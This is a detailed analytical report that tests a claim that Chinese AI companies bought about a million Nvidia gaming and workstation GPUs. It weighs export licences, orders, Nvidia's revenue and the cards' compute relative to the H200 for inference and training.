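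The two accounts can be partly reconciled. An import ban would not stop Colorful from selling cards already in China or building more with GPUs it had already imported. Customs may also have enforced the ban loosely, or dropped it without announcing it. *Government reportedly restricts the import of Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 gaming chips* (2026), an entry in the trade database Global Trade Alert, lists the measure as in force with no end date, but it dates from the week after the ban and relies on press reports. The Financial Times account is the stronger one because of the document, so imports probably fell sharply after the middle of May, though it is much less certain that they stopped.

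China acted against the RTX 6000D earlier, through its internet regulator's September 2025 instruction. The next month Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that customs officers were checking shipments at major ports to enforce the policy. According to The Next Web, the government argued that accelerators from Huawei and Cambricon now matched the RTX 6000D and the H20 on the relevant work.

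### Narrowing the list by date

The count can include the RTX PRO 5500 only as undelivered orders, since Stan reports that Nvidia told customers to expect early samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027. Even those orders are unlikely to be included, because three companies alone had ordered more than three million of the cards, which would probably have put the total far above one million.

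The RTX 6000D is also unlikely to account for many of the cards, although it looked like the obvious candidate in mid-2025. Saleem thought it quite likely that the card would sell very well once it reached Chinese companies, and bank analysts forecast that Nvidia would make 1.5 million to 2 million of them by the end of the year, enough to supply the whole million.

The expected demand for the RTX 6000D did not appear, and Reuters reported in September 2025 that some large Chinese technology companies had chosen not to order it. Buyers hoped Washington would allow a better card, and those who had tested samples found the RTX 6000D slower than the RTX 5090, which they could get on the grey market for less than half the price. The regulator's instruction came the same week, so it is hard to tell how much of the later weakness in demand was the buyers' own choice. Companies may have bought leftover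 stock in 2026, when computing power was scarcer and an RTX 5090 cost as much as an RTX 6000D had a year before, but there is no report that they did. Nvidia had stopped supplying new ones.

The RTX 4090 D and the original RTX 5090 D both left the regular market before autumn 2025. Traders may have had some in stock, and others are sold second-hand, but neither source is likely to account for hundreds of thousands of cards in 2026.

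That leaves the RTX 5090 D V2 as the strongest candidate. Nvidia could sell it to China from August 2025, so buyers had at least nine months before the reported ban. It was also the fastest gaming card that Nvidia could legally ship there. The Next Web put its sales at a low single-digit percentage of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, which the company expected to reach $91 billion in the following quarter. Even 1% of that would be $910 million, or about 400,000 cards a quarter at the Chinese launch price of around $2,300. Nvidia receives only part of the retail price, so the number of cards would be higher. The Next Web did not show how it reached the percentage, and the sales include cards for gamers. But if the percentage is roughly right, Nvidia was supplying enough of these cards for companies to have bought several hundred thousand before the ban.

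The RTX PRO 5000 was also on sale throughout the period. It has two or three times the memory of the RTX 5090 D V2, the same bandwidth, and less than 90% of the TPP. It was arguably the better card for running large language models, though workstation cards cost more and Nvidia generally makes far fewer of them.

### Named models and inferred models

No account of the one-million figure names the GPU models. Several sources name cards that Chinese buyers were using or ordering for AI around the same time, which is useful but indirect evidence.

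The best-documented of these is the RTX 5090 D V2. Reporting on the import ban, Tom's Hardware and The Next Web both wrote that AI developers or companies had been using it because they could not get Nvidia's data-centre chips. The Next Web described buyers who could install the card in racks at scale, for training as well as inference, but Asia Times described gamers and "hobbyist" AI developers. Hobbyists would not buy hundreds of thousands of cards, and the Financial Times figure is supposed to cover technology companies. If Asia Times is right about the typical user, this model would account for much less of the million than its sales suggest.

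Sources also name the RTX 5090, including 字母榜, which describes vendors who modify the card for AI work. For *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), Gamers Nexus reporters travelled through Asia and met middlemen who connect buyers with suppliers of restricted Nvidia GPUs, and repairers who salvage parts from broken GPUs and modify them by hand. They found that people in China treat this as an ordinary market. Such an open trade could supply many cards, but the investigation does not show how many went to large companies, which have more to lose than small server builders if caught with restricted goods.

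According to the reporting, the RTX PRO 5500 had not yet arrived, and few companies had wanted the RTX 6000D.

It is only an inference that the companies bought the RTX PRO 5000. The phrase "gaming and workstation" implies that the count includes at least one workstation model, and the RTX PRO 5000 was the most powerful one that was both legal under the US rules and available at the time. The inference would be wrong if the insiders meant leftover RTX 6000Ds, smuggled cards such as the 96 GB RTX PRO 6000, or orders for the RTX PRO 5500. The case for the RTX 5080 and other small gaming cards is even weaker, because no source connects them with the purchases.

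The Tom's Hardware headline calls the chips "export control-compliant", which is strictly true of the RTX 5090 D V2 and the RTX PRO 5000 but not of the RTX 5090. Either the insiders left smuggled cards out of the count or the headline uses the term loosely. The article's opening paragraphs don't make clear which.

The most likely mix is a large number of RTX 5090 D V2s, most of them bought before mid-May 2026, plus smaller numbers of RTX PRO 5000s and smuggled RTX 5090s. The share of each model is guesswork, but it makes a large difference to what the companies got. A million RTX 5090 D V2s would have 24 million GB of memory in total, while a million RTX PRO 5000s of the higher-memory version would have 72 million GB.

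## Checking the number against orders, licences, deliveries and sales

Reports about Nvidia chips in China count four different things. An order is a buyer's request, which the seller may fill late, in part or not at all. An export licence is the US government's permission to ship up to a stated number of chips, and the exporter may never use it. A delivery is a chip that has reached the buyer. A recorded sale is revenue in Nvidia's accounts. For a graphics card, Nvidia usually records that revenue when it supplies a card maker or distributor, some time before anyone puts the card in a server.

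If "bought" means completed purchases, the one million figure is closest to a count of deliveries. Neither Nvidia nor the US or Chinese government publishes how many gaming and workstation cards are delivered to Chinese companies, so readers can check the figure only indirectly.

### Orders for the RTX PRO 5500

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered three million cards, about half of Chinese demand for this model. According to Reuters' sources, as Stan relays them, orders from all customers in China had passed six million by 20 October 2026. At the $11,400 per card that the three large companies were paying, six million cards would cost $68 billion.

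Two weeks later Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report that put the orders at $70 billion and the price at $11,000 per card, or about 6.4 million cards. The total for all Chinese buyers had probably hardly changed. The article presents the $70 billion as a rise from the earlier $35 billion, but that figure covered only three companies. Reuters and Bloomberg therefore roughly agree on the size of the orders, although they may have spoken to some of the same people.

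Nvidia expects to supply far fewer cards than that. The table sets out the three forecasts, each of which comes from unnamed sources.

| Forecast | Reported by | Period | Cards for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% of the quantities requested | Reuters, October | Not stated | 300,000 to 600,000, if it applies to six million orders |
| At most 3 million cards made worldwide | Reuters, October | 2027 | Unknown |
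| "Some tens of thousands, or roughly 1%" | Bloomberg, November | The next few months | About 64,000, if it applies to 6.4 million orders |

The forecasts of 1% and of 5% to 10% probably differ because they cover different periods. Bloomberg's sources described the months after early November. Commercial deliveries were due to begin only in the first quarter of 2027, so those months include little more than the start of production. The Reuters source gave a share of everything that Nvidia's partners had asked for, which more naturally means the whole order, however long Nvidia takes to fill it.

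If Nvidia delivered 64,000 cards to China in the first quarter of 2027 and kept up that pace, Chinese buyers would have 256,000 by the end of the year, or 4% of what they ordered. Production usually speeds up after a launch, so deliveries could reach 5% or more of the order. Reaching 10% would take about 600,000 cards, a fifth of Nvidia's maximum output that year.

The outlook may also have worsened between the two reports. Two of Reuters' sources expected Nvidia to give much of its capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips, to Rubin, its next data-centre platform. New US export rules were another risk, which Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026) listed among the uncertainties facing Nvidia in mid-November.

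The percentages are a poor measure of supply because they fall whenever buyers order more. If buyers had ordered ten million cards, as Korean media were reporting by early December, a supply of 300,000 would fill 3% of orders instead of 5%. Buyers who expect to receive a twentieth of what they order also have a good reason to order more than they need.

No company had received any of these cards by October 2026, and even under the highest forecast, China would have fewer than a million at the end of 2027.

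The orders do show that the buyers had money for more chips than they could get. Three companies were ready to commit $35 billion to RTX PRO 5500 cards, mainly for inference, even though they might wait a year for them. A gaming card that could do some of the same work cost about a fifth as much. A million of those would have cost $2.3 billion, less than 7% of what the three companies had offered. They could easily afford a million gaming cards, but it is less clear whether they could find that many.

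### Licences for data-centre chips

Another number close to a million appeared in November 2026, in US licence records that the Commerce Department normally keeps confidential. It is easy to mistake for confirmation of the Financial Times figure. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power under export-control law to publish the records, according to the committee's press release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the department had approved about a quarter of them. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number as 879,868.

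The approvals cover data-centre chips such as Nvidia's H200 and the comparable MI325X from its rival AMD, so they cover different products from the one million. Approval records would not include gaming and workstation cards within the US limits.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) breaks down the largest approvals by buyer and manufacturer. The table counts each subsidiary's chips under its parent company.

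| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| DiDi (ride-hailing) | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou (short videos) | None listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD (cars) | 4,000 | None listed |
| Total for these buyers | 272,000 | 300,000 |

The remaining 308,000 or so went to buyers that EconoTimes does not list. Even if all of those were Nvidia chips, Nvidia's part of the approvals would be at most 580,000, so a headline crediting Nvidia with nearly 900,000 licensed chips would be wrong.

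The figure of 75,000 appears seven times, for companies as different as Alibaba and DiDi. They are very unlikely to have all needed the same number of chips, so the figure looks like a ceiling that the department applied to each licence. If it is, the approvals are weak evidence of how many chips each company wanted.

The tables date from 11 May 2026 and list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped". Even specialists can confuse approvals with shipments. Chris McGuire, a former US official who works on technology competition with China, told Reuters that over 30% of the AI chips "sent to China" had gone to companies on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies. Approvals for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD come to 31% of the total, but most of the chips had not been shipped.

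### What happened to the licensed chips

AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, traces the H200 from approval to delivery. In May, Reuters reported that the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip but none had received any. In July, a Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were "very few". Reuters has since reported that several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 each. If "several" means three to five, that is 30,000 to 50,000 chips in total.

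Nvidia's accounts also suggest a total in the tens of thousands. In its filing for the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) reported that shipments to China of its Hopper data-centre chips, the generation that includes the H200, brought in less than 1% of its $89.0 billion data-centre revenue, or less than $890 million. Even at $20,000 each, a low guess for a chip much more powerful than the $12,000 H20, this would be fewer than 45,000 chips. The quarter may not include all the deliveries that Reuters heard about.

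Chinese companies had therefore probably received less than a fifth of the 272,000 Nvidia chips approved for the buyers in the table, and an even smaller share of all the Nvidia chips approved. AMD responded to the release of the records by saying that it follows export law, but it did not say how many MI325Xs it had delivered.

Nvidia blames the Chinese government, which restricted the sales after the US had allowed them. The licences also made the H200 less profitable. They require the chips to be inspected in the United States before delivery, so Nvidia has to import them and incurs a 25% tariff, which it has been unable to pass on to buyers. Demand fell so far that the company took a $0.4 billion charge for surplus H200 stock and purchase commitments. It told Reuters in November that it had stopped shipping the chip to China. In its forecast for the quarter to January 2027, Nvidia assumes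 no revenue from data-centre computing products in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

These deliveries make the one million more believable in one respect, because companies that had hoped for hundreds of thousands of data-centre chips received only a small part of them and so had a strong reason to buy whatever else was on sale. But the H200 also shows how far applications and approvals can exceed deliveries. Applications for 3.4 million chips of all kinds led to approvals for 880,000 and known deliveries of perhaps 50,000. Such a large gap is unlikely for gaming cards, because a Chinese company could buy most of them from a distributor's stock without a US licence.

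### What a million cards would cost

A million cards would cost $2.3 billion at the launch price of the RTX 5090 D V2 and $11.4 billion at the price of the RTX PRO 5500. The total at list prices is probably near the low end, because the RTX 5090 D V2 is the most likely model for most of the purchases. A mix of 800,000 of those gaming cards and 200,000 RTX PRO 5000 workstation cards would cost $2.8 billion, assuming $5,000 per workstation card.

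Nvidia receives only part of this money. Chinese retail prices include 13% value-added tax. The shop, the distributor and the card maker each keep a margin, and the card maker also pays for the circuit board, cooler and assembly. Nvidia does not publish what it charges card makers for a GPU, but half the retail price is a reasonable working assumption for a gaming card. Nvidia's share is probably higher for a workstation card.

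Nvidia also does not benefit directly when traders raise their prices. When a company paid more than $7,000 for an RTX 5090 in 2026, the $5,000 above the launch price went to the traders. Chinese buyers could therefore have spent several billion dollars more on these cards than the list prices suggest, without the extra spending appearing in Nvidia's accounts.

### Gaming and workstation revenue

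Nvidia used to report its gaming revenue separately. It was $4.3 billion in the quarter to October 2025, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*. In the quarter to April 2026, the company replaced its old categories with two, Data Center and Edge Computing. Nvidia defines Edge Computing to include PCs, game consoles, workstations and equipment for mobile phone networks. Gaming and workstation cards now fall mostly into this category, so readers can no longer tell how much revenue comes from either.

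Nvidia also recalculated earlier quarters under the new categories. On that basis, Edge Computing revenue was $5.8 billion in the quarter to October 2025, so gaming made up roughly three-quarters of it. The table uses Nvidia's figures up to July 2026. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) gives the latest figure, calculated by subtracting Data Center revenue from the total.

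| Quarter ending in | Edge Computing revenue | Same quarter a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $5.81 billion | $3.75 billion |
| April 2026 | $6.37 billion | $4.95 billion |
| July 2026 | $7.20 billion | $5.65 billion |
| October 2026 | $8.2 billion | $5.79 billion |
| Four quarters | $27.6 billion | $20.1 billion |

These four quarters run from late October 2025 to late October 2026, which is close to the most likely period for the million cards. The next table compares what Nvidia would have received for the cards with its Edge Computing revenue over the four quarters and with the growth in that revenue, about $7.4 billion. The comparison is based on the assumption that Nvidia receives half of what the buyers pay.

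| A million cards | Buyers pay | Nvidia receives | Share of Edge Computing revenue | Share of its growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All RTX 5090 D V2 | $2.3 billion | $1.15 billion | 4% | 15% |
| 800,000 RTX 5090 D V2 and 200,000 RTX PRO 5000 | $2.8 billion | $1.4 billion | 5% | 19% |
| All at the price of the RTX PRO 5500 | $11.4 billion | $5.7 billion | 21% | 77% |

Nvidia's revenue could easily include the sale of a million gaming cards. Even if Nvidia kept the whole retail price, they would make up only 8% of the category's revenue. A million cards at the price of the RTX PRO 5500 would be much harder to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue, because Chinese companies would have had to account for most of the category's worldwide growth.

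The same figures help test The Next Web's statement that sales of the RTX 5090 D V2 were a low single-digit percentage of Nvidia's quarterly revenue. In the quarter to April 2026, 1% of revenue was $816 million, or 13% of Edge Computing revenue, which is believable for a popular card in a large market. But 3% would be $2.4 billion, or 38% of worldwide Edge Computing revenue, which is hard to believe for a single model made for one country. If the statement is right at all, the percentage was probably close to 1%. At $1,150 per card, that would still mean about 700,000 cards in one quarter, including those that went to gamers.

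Nvidia's explanation of the growth only partly fits the story. The company attributes the rise in Edge Computing revenue in the quarter to July to strong sales of workstation products, and says consumer PC sales were slower because memory and complete systems had become expensive. Strong workstation sales would be expected if companies were buying these cards for AI, but Nvidia does not say who bought them or where.

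The weakness in consumer sales is harder to interpret. China reportedly banned imports of the RTX 5090 D V2 three weeks into that quarter, which could have contributed, but Nvidia does not mention the ban in its explanation.

Nvidia may have counted some of the million cards outside Edge Computing. It also divides its revenue between two business segments, and one of them, Graphics, brought in $7.92 billion in the quarter to July. That is $0.72 billion more than Edge Computing, so Nvidia must have counted at least that much Graphics revenue under Data Center. It does not identify the products, but Data Center includes a customer group called Hyperscale, which covers public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. If Nvidia sold graphics cards for use in ByteDance's or Tencent's servers, it could well have counted them there.

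### Revenue from China

Nvidia's revenue from China looks like a more direct test. It was $7.9 billion in the quarter to July 2026, almost double that of a year earlier. *Segment Information*, a note to Nvidia's annual accounts, gives $19.7 billion for the year to January 2026. Combining this with the half-year figures in the July filing gives $18.5 billion for the four quarters to July 2026. If Nvidia received half the retail price, a million RTX 5090 D V2s would account for about 6% of that total, so this revenue is also large enough to include them.

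But Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters, which weakens the test. For a gaming card, that customer is usually the card maker. Revenue from a GPU for an RTX 5090 D V2 therefore counts as Chinese if the buyer is Colorful, a Chinese company, but as Taiwanese if the buyer is Asus, even when Asus will sell the card in Shenzhen. Revenue from smuggled RTX 5090s could appear under almost any country.

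The method also includes revenue from chips that never go to China in the Chinese figure. H200 shipments accounted for less than $0.9 billion of the $7.9 billion in the July quarter, which leaves at least $7.0 billion for other products. Graphics cards cannot explain most of this, because Nvidia's worldwide Edge Computing revenue was only $7.2 billion. A likely explanation is that Chinese server makers such as Lenovo bought data-centre products for servers that they sold abroad. The $7.9 billion is therefore much higher than the value of the Nvidia chips that entered China.

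Differences in timing also make the comparison less exact. Nvidia may record the sale of a GPU one quarter before the card maker ships the finished card, and a technology company may buy that card from a trader some months later. Cards that Chinese companies bought in early 2026 could therefore appear in Nvidia's revenue for late 2025. The resale of a second-hand card adds nothing to Nvidia's revenue but may still be counted in the million.

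### How plausible a million is

Chinese AI companies could plausibly have bought a million gaming and workstation cards in about a year. They had the money and could not get many data-centre chips, and Nvidia's revenue is large enough to include sales of that many cards. Supply is the more serious constraint, but Nvidia was making enough cards if sales of the RTX 5090 D V2 really reached 1% of its revenue.

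Nvidia's accounts still support the exact number only weakly, because half a million or two million RTX 5090 D V2s would have fitted them almost as well. Two million would have brought Nvidia about $2.3 billion, or 8% of its Edge Computing revenue. The accounts are strong evidence only against a much larger claim, such as ten million gaming cards, or against the idea that the companies had already received a million cards as expensive as the RTX PRO 5500.

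No filing can confirm or refute the number, because Nvidia does not publish how many cards of each model it sells or who ends up with them.

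## Converting a million cards into AI computing capacity

A million RTX 5090 D V2s, the gaming card that Chinese companies most likely bought, can do roughly the work of 170,000 to 300,000 H200 data-centre chips. The range is wide because AI tasks make different demands on a chip. How fast a chip writes an answer depends mostly on its memory bandwidth, while how fast it reads a long prompt depends on its arithmetic speed. Running a large model also requires enough memory to hold it.

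### How a chip generates text

Language models generate text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. To choose each token, the chip multiplies numbers that represent the text so far by the model's parameters, layer by layer. It must add that token to the text before it can repeat the calculation for the next one.

A model's parameters take up gigabytes, but an RTX 5090 can keep only about 100 MB of data on the processor itself, so it has to fetch the parameters from the card's memory again for each token it writes. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, call this stage memory-bound, because the chip can calculate faster than the data arrives. When the chip reads a user's prompt, it already has all the tokens and can process them together, so it can fetch the parameters once for thousands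 of tokens. According to *FengHuang* (2025), a study of memory for AI chips, the model Qwen3 needs about 100 times as much data per calculation when it writes as when it reads a prompt.

Bandwidth therefore puts a ceiling on writing speed:

tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8.2 billion parameters, fits easily on one card. At one byte per parameter, the card must read 8.2 GB to generate each token. The RTX 5090 D V2 reads 1,344 GB per second, so it can generate at most 164 tokens per second for one user. The H200 reads 4,800 GB per second and can generate at most 585. Using two bytes per parameter halves both speeds, and using half a byte doubles them, which is why operators like to compress their models.

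The chip also reads a cache of intermediate results from earlier in the conversation, so it doesn't have to recalculate them. For Qwen3-8B, the cache takes about 0.15 MB per token, or 1.2 GB for a conversation of 8,192 tokens. Reading that much data lowers the card's ceiling from 164 tokens per second to 143.

### Serving many users at once

A card usually works on a batch of conversations together, because running one at a time would waste most of its arithmetic capacity. At each step, it reads the parameters once to produce one token for every conversation in the batch. *Inference Arithmetic*, an online explainer, gives the time per step as the combined size of the parameters and all the conversations' caches, divided by the card's memory bandwidth.

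Serving more users at once adds little time until the arithmetic takes as long as reading from memory. For short conversations with an 8-bit model, the H200 reaches that point at about 206 users and the RTX 5090 D V2 at about 220 at most. The numbers are close because the two chips have a similar ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth, although the H200 is more than three times as fast on both.

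With long conversations, the memory fills up first because each user needs a separate cache. A 24 GB card running Qwen3-8B has room for about 13 conversations of 8,192 tokens and can produce about 730 tokens per second in total. An H200 has room for about 109 and can produce about 3,700. The card's output falls from 28% of the H200's with one user to about 20%, although neither chip's bandwidth has changed. These conversation counts and speeds are upper limits, since a real system also needs memory for other data.

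### When the model does not fit

Many of the models that Chinese companies offer are much larger than Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has roughly 700 billion parameters. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a blog post on inference, notes that the model uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. But different tokens need different parts of the model, so the operator has to keep all of it in memory, and a large batch will use nearly all of it at every step.

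At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek V3 takes up about 700 GB. Five H200s can hold it, and a standard server with eight has more than 400 GB left for users' caches. Holding it on RTX 5090 D V2s takes at least 30 cards, spread across four eight-card servers. Matching the H200 server's total memory would take 47. Nine RTX PRO 5500s would be enough to hold the model, which helps explain why buyers wanted that card so much.

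An operator can split a model across cards in two ways. The first gives each card a few complete layers. The cards exchange little data, but each token has to pass through them one after another, so a single user's answer comes no faster than it would from one card with enough memory. The second gives every card a slice of every layer. The cards read their slices at the same time, but they have to combine their results within each layer before going on.

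The second method depends on fast links. Ma and Patterson argue that the delay before a message arrives matters more here than bandwidth, because the cards exchange small messages very often. Gaming cards have long delays because Nvidia leaves out NVLink and disables direct transfers between the cards over the computer's standard slots, so data has to go through the computer's main memory. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a cluster of RTX 5090s at Tsinghua University. With the normal driver, a message took 14.3 microseconds and data moved in one direction at 31.5 GB per second. After the researchers modified the driver to allow direct transfers, the delay fell to 0.4 microseconds and the speed rose to 56 GB per second.

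Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and cards that share it must exchange results about twice per layer, so a delay of 14 microseconds per exchange adds at least one millisecond to every token. A single RTX 5090 needs 4.6 milliseconds per token to read the model. Two cards that each read half need 2.3 milliseconds, and the delay raises the total to 3.3, so the pair is only about 1.4 times as fast as one card. Larger batches spread the delay over more users, but they also increase the amount of data the cards must exchange.

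### A million cards in H200s

The number of H200 equivalents is the card's specification divided by the H200's, times a million. The H200 does 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832.

| Measure | RTX 5090 D V2 | H200 | Card as a share of an H200 | A million cards equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,750 | 15,832 | 30% | 300,000 H200s |
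| Memory bandwidth | 1,344 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s | 28% | 280,000 H200s |
| Memory capacity | 24 GB | 141 GB | 17% | 170,000 H200s |

The memory result is the lowest because Nvidia gave the card little memory relative to how fast it can read that memory. The RTX 5090 D V2 can read its entire memory 56 times per second, compared with 34 times for the H200. The card therefore suits small models but not large ones.

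Bandwidth is the best measure when a company uses the cards to generate answers with a model that fits on one card. Memory capacity is better for large models and long conversations. TPP suits prompt reading and training, but it needs more care than the other two because it treats all number formats alike.

Unlike the H200, the card can calculate with 4-bit numbers. On a model compressed to 4 bits, the card does up to 1,188 trillion operations per second, while the H200 has to use its 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion. On that comparison, a million cards equal about 600,000 H200s.

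The H200 equivalent is lower for training. Chips add up long series of products during training, and they usually keep the running total in 32 bits to limit rounding errors. Luo and colleagues note that Nvidia makes its gaming cards do this at half speed. The RTX 5090 therefore reaches only 419 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 21% of the H200's speed. The RTX 5090 D V2 may be slower still, but Nvidia has not published how the cut to its AI arithmetic affects this mode. A million cards would equal about 210,000 H200s for training if the cut has no effect and about 150,000 if it applies in full.

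The cards compare worst with the H200 on the speed of the links between chips. In the Tsinghua cluster, two cards exchanged 32 GB per second, counting both directions, with the normal driver and 111 GB per second with a modified one. NVLink on the H200 moves 900 GB per second. By this measure, a million cards are worth about 36,000 H200s, or 123,000 with the modified driver. These figures are poor estimates of total capacity, because many tasks need little communication between chips, but they show why the cards are so much weaker in large groups.

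The mix of models also changes the answer.

| A million cards | By TPP | By bandwidth | By memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All RTX 5090 D V2 | 300,000 | 280,000 | 170,000 |
| All RTX 5090 | 420,000 | 370,000 | 230,000 |
| All RTX PRO 5000 with 72 GB | 260,000 | 280,000 | 510,000 |
| 800,000 RTX 5090 D V2 and 200,000 RTX PRO 5000 with 72 GB | 290,000 | 280,000 | 240,000 |

If the workstation cards made up a fifth of the purchases, total memory would rise by 40%, while the other two results would hardly change.

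For most inference, a reasonable estimate is that a million cards are equivalent to 200,000 to 300,000 H200s. The number of cards is also uncertain. If it was 600,000, the range would be 120,000 to 180,000 H200s, still more than twice the 30,000 to 50,000 that Chinese internet companies had probably received.

### Measured speeds in inference

Specifications set upper limits that real systems don't reach. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, rented gaming cards and measured how fast they served several small models using vLLM, a widely used inference program. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B, compressed to 4 bits, in total tokens per second across all users.

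| Test | One RTX 5090 | Two RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|
| 8 users, prompts of 8,192 tokens | 411 | 530 |
| 64 users, prompts of about 2,000 tokens, three specialised versions of the model | 1,683 | 1,492 |
| 64 users, prompts of 128 to 512 tokens | 4,678 | 4,466 |

With short prompts, a single card gave each of the 64 users about 73 tokens per second, much faster than people read, and the first token arrived after 131 milliseconds. With long prompts, the card's total output was less than a tenth as high. It reached a little over 40% of the roughly 950 tokens per second that bandwidth alone would have allowed, but that limit does not account for the time the card had to spend reading the prompts.

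The second card helped much less than its price would suggest. It raised output by 29% with long prompts, close to the gain expected from the delay between cards, but by only 14% with the larger model Gemma3-12B. In the other two tests, the pair was slower than one card. Knoop and Holtmann attribute the slowdown in the test with specialised versions to the overhead of coordinating the cards, and they conclude that the main benefit of a second card is room for longer prompts.

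These results favour companies that run a complete small model on each card. The RTX 5090 D V2 has three-quarters of the RTX 5090's bandwidth, so it might produce about 3,500 tokens per second in the test with short prompts. A million cards working separately would produce 3.5 billion tokens per second. But those tokens would come from an 8-billion-parameter model, which is far less capable than the models behind leading chatbots.

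Compressing Qwen3-8B from 16 bits to 4 made it 58% faster in the long-prompt test but lowered its accuracy by about two percentage points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and common sense. Gemma3-12B lost up to four points.

### Measured speeds in training

Training needs much more memory than inference. Besides the parameters, the chip has to store the corrections it calculates for them and a record of earlier corrections. With a standard method this record takes 8 bytes per parameter, so the record for a model with 3 billion parameters would fill a 24 GB card by itself.

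Software can work around the limit by keeping some data in the computer's main memory. Schultheis and Alistarh (2025) did this in *LLMQ* with RTX 4090s, which have the same 24 GB as the RTX 5090 D V2. One card trained a 7-billion-parameter model at 4,300 tokens per second. Four cards in one computer trained a 32-billion-parameter model at 3,400 tokens per second, running at about half their theoretical arithmetic speed. *MegaTrain* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a single RTX 3090, an older 24 GB card, but at only 30 trillion operations per second.

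A model that fits into memory may still be impractical to train. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 640 billion tokens for one with 32 billion parameters. The four RTX 4090s would take nearly six years to process that many. A company that wants to train such a model from scratch needs hundreds or thousands of cards working together, and the links between them then become the main obstacle.

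The Tsinghua cluster is the best public test of this. Luo and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens, using 24 RTX 5090s for the first ten days and 96 for another seven. The model scored better than Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B, released in 2024, and came close to that model's successor.

Each card did 238 trillion operations per second in the first stage and 192 trillion in the second. Four times as many cards therefore gave 3.2 times the total speed. That is a good result for gaming hardware, but it took considerable effort. The researchers connected the servers with the kind of fast network that data centres use, modified Nvidia's drivers, and avoided splitting individual layers across cards because this would have required too much communication. Avoiding that communication would have been harder with a much larger model.

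The researchers put the computing cost at $6,900 and calculate that the RTX 5090 gives 2.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the H200. This overstates the RTX 5090's advantage, because its price of $0.31 per hour is the researchers' own cost of hardware and electricity spread over five years, while the $4.00 for the H200 is a rental price that includes the provider's profit. Still, the gap is large enough that gaming cards could well be the cheaper choice for training small models.

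### ByteDance's tests with linked desktop chips

On 2 December 2026 The Information reported that Chinese companies were trying something similar. Liu's *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* reports that ByteDance and others had recently found they could train AI models by linking large numbers of Nvidia's desktop chips. The report cites three people with direct knowledge of the matter.

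In a Korean account of the report, 정 adds that the finding came from early tests of pretraining small models on the RTX PRO 5500. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. 정 also warns of higher power use and running costs, but does not give the number of cards, the size of the models or the training speed, so readers cannot compare the tests with the Tsinghua cluster.

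Nvidia had promised early samples only for December, so the companies must have received some cards sooner or tested a similar model. Either way, they probably did not have thousands of RTX PRO 5500s for their tests.

The report is believable, because a university group had already trained a small model on 96 gaming cards, and the RTX PRO 5500 has more than twice as much memory as each of those cards. It also shows that companies can use graphics cards for training as well as inference. Stan relayed in October that the large buyers planned to use the RTX PRO 5500 mainly for inference, and they can still do so if they train on some of the cards.

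Training at home has also become more valuable to these companies because renting chips abroad is getting harder. According to 정, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence on 16 November for exports of AI chips to foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

It is less clear that the million cards could train a leading model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and training takes about six operations for every token and every parameter in use, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand cards that each managed 192 trillion operations per second would finish in about 20 days, but no public test shows that so many cards could sustain that speed together. The Tsinghua cards ran a fifth slower when their number rose from 24 to 96, on a model 350 times smaller than DeepSeek V3. Companies with more engineers may do better, but the evidence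 so far supports using these cards to train small models and adapt medium-sized ones, not to replace data-centre chips for the largest.

### Power and cooling

A million cards at the RTX 5090's maximum of 575 watts would draw 575 megawatts, about the output of a mid-sized power station. The 280,000 H200s that match them in bandwidth would draw 196 megawatts. Inference usually draws less than the maximum. In Knoop and Holtmann's tests, one RTX 5090 drew 309 watts with many short requests and 390 watts with very long prompts. At those rates, a million cards would draw about 310 to 390 megawatts. Training would probably come closer to the maximum.

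At full power, the difference of 379 megawatts would cost about $400 million a year at $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, a typical US commercial rate. That is a sixth of the cards' total launch price, so the expense would not have deterred a buyer who was short of chips, but it makes the cards more expensive to run for several years.

The cards also need more supporting equipment than the H200s. At eight per server, a million cards fill 125,000 servers, compared with 35,000 for the H200s. Every server needs its own processors, main memory and network connection, all of which use power and produce heat.

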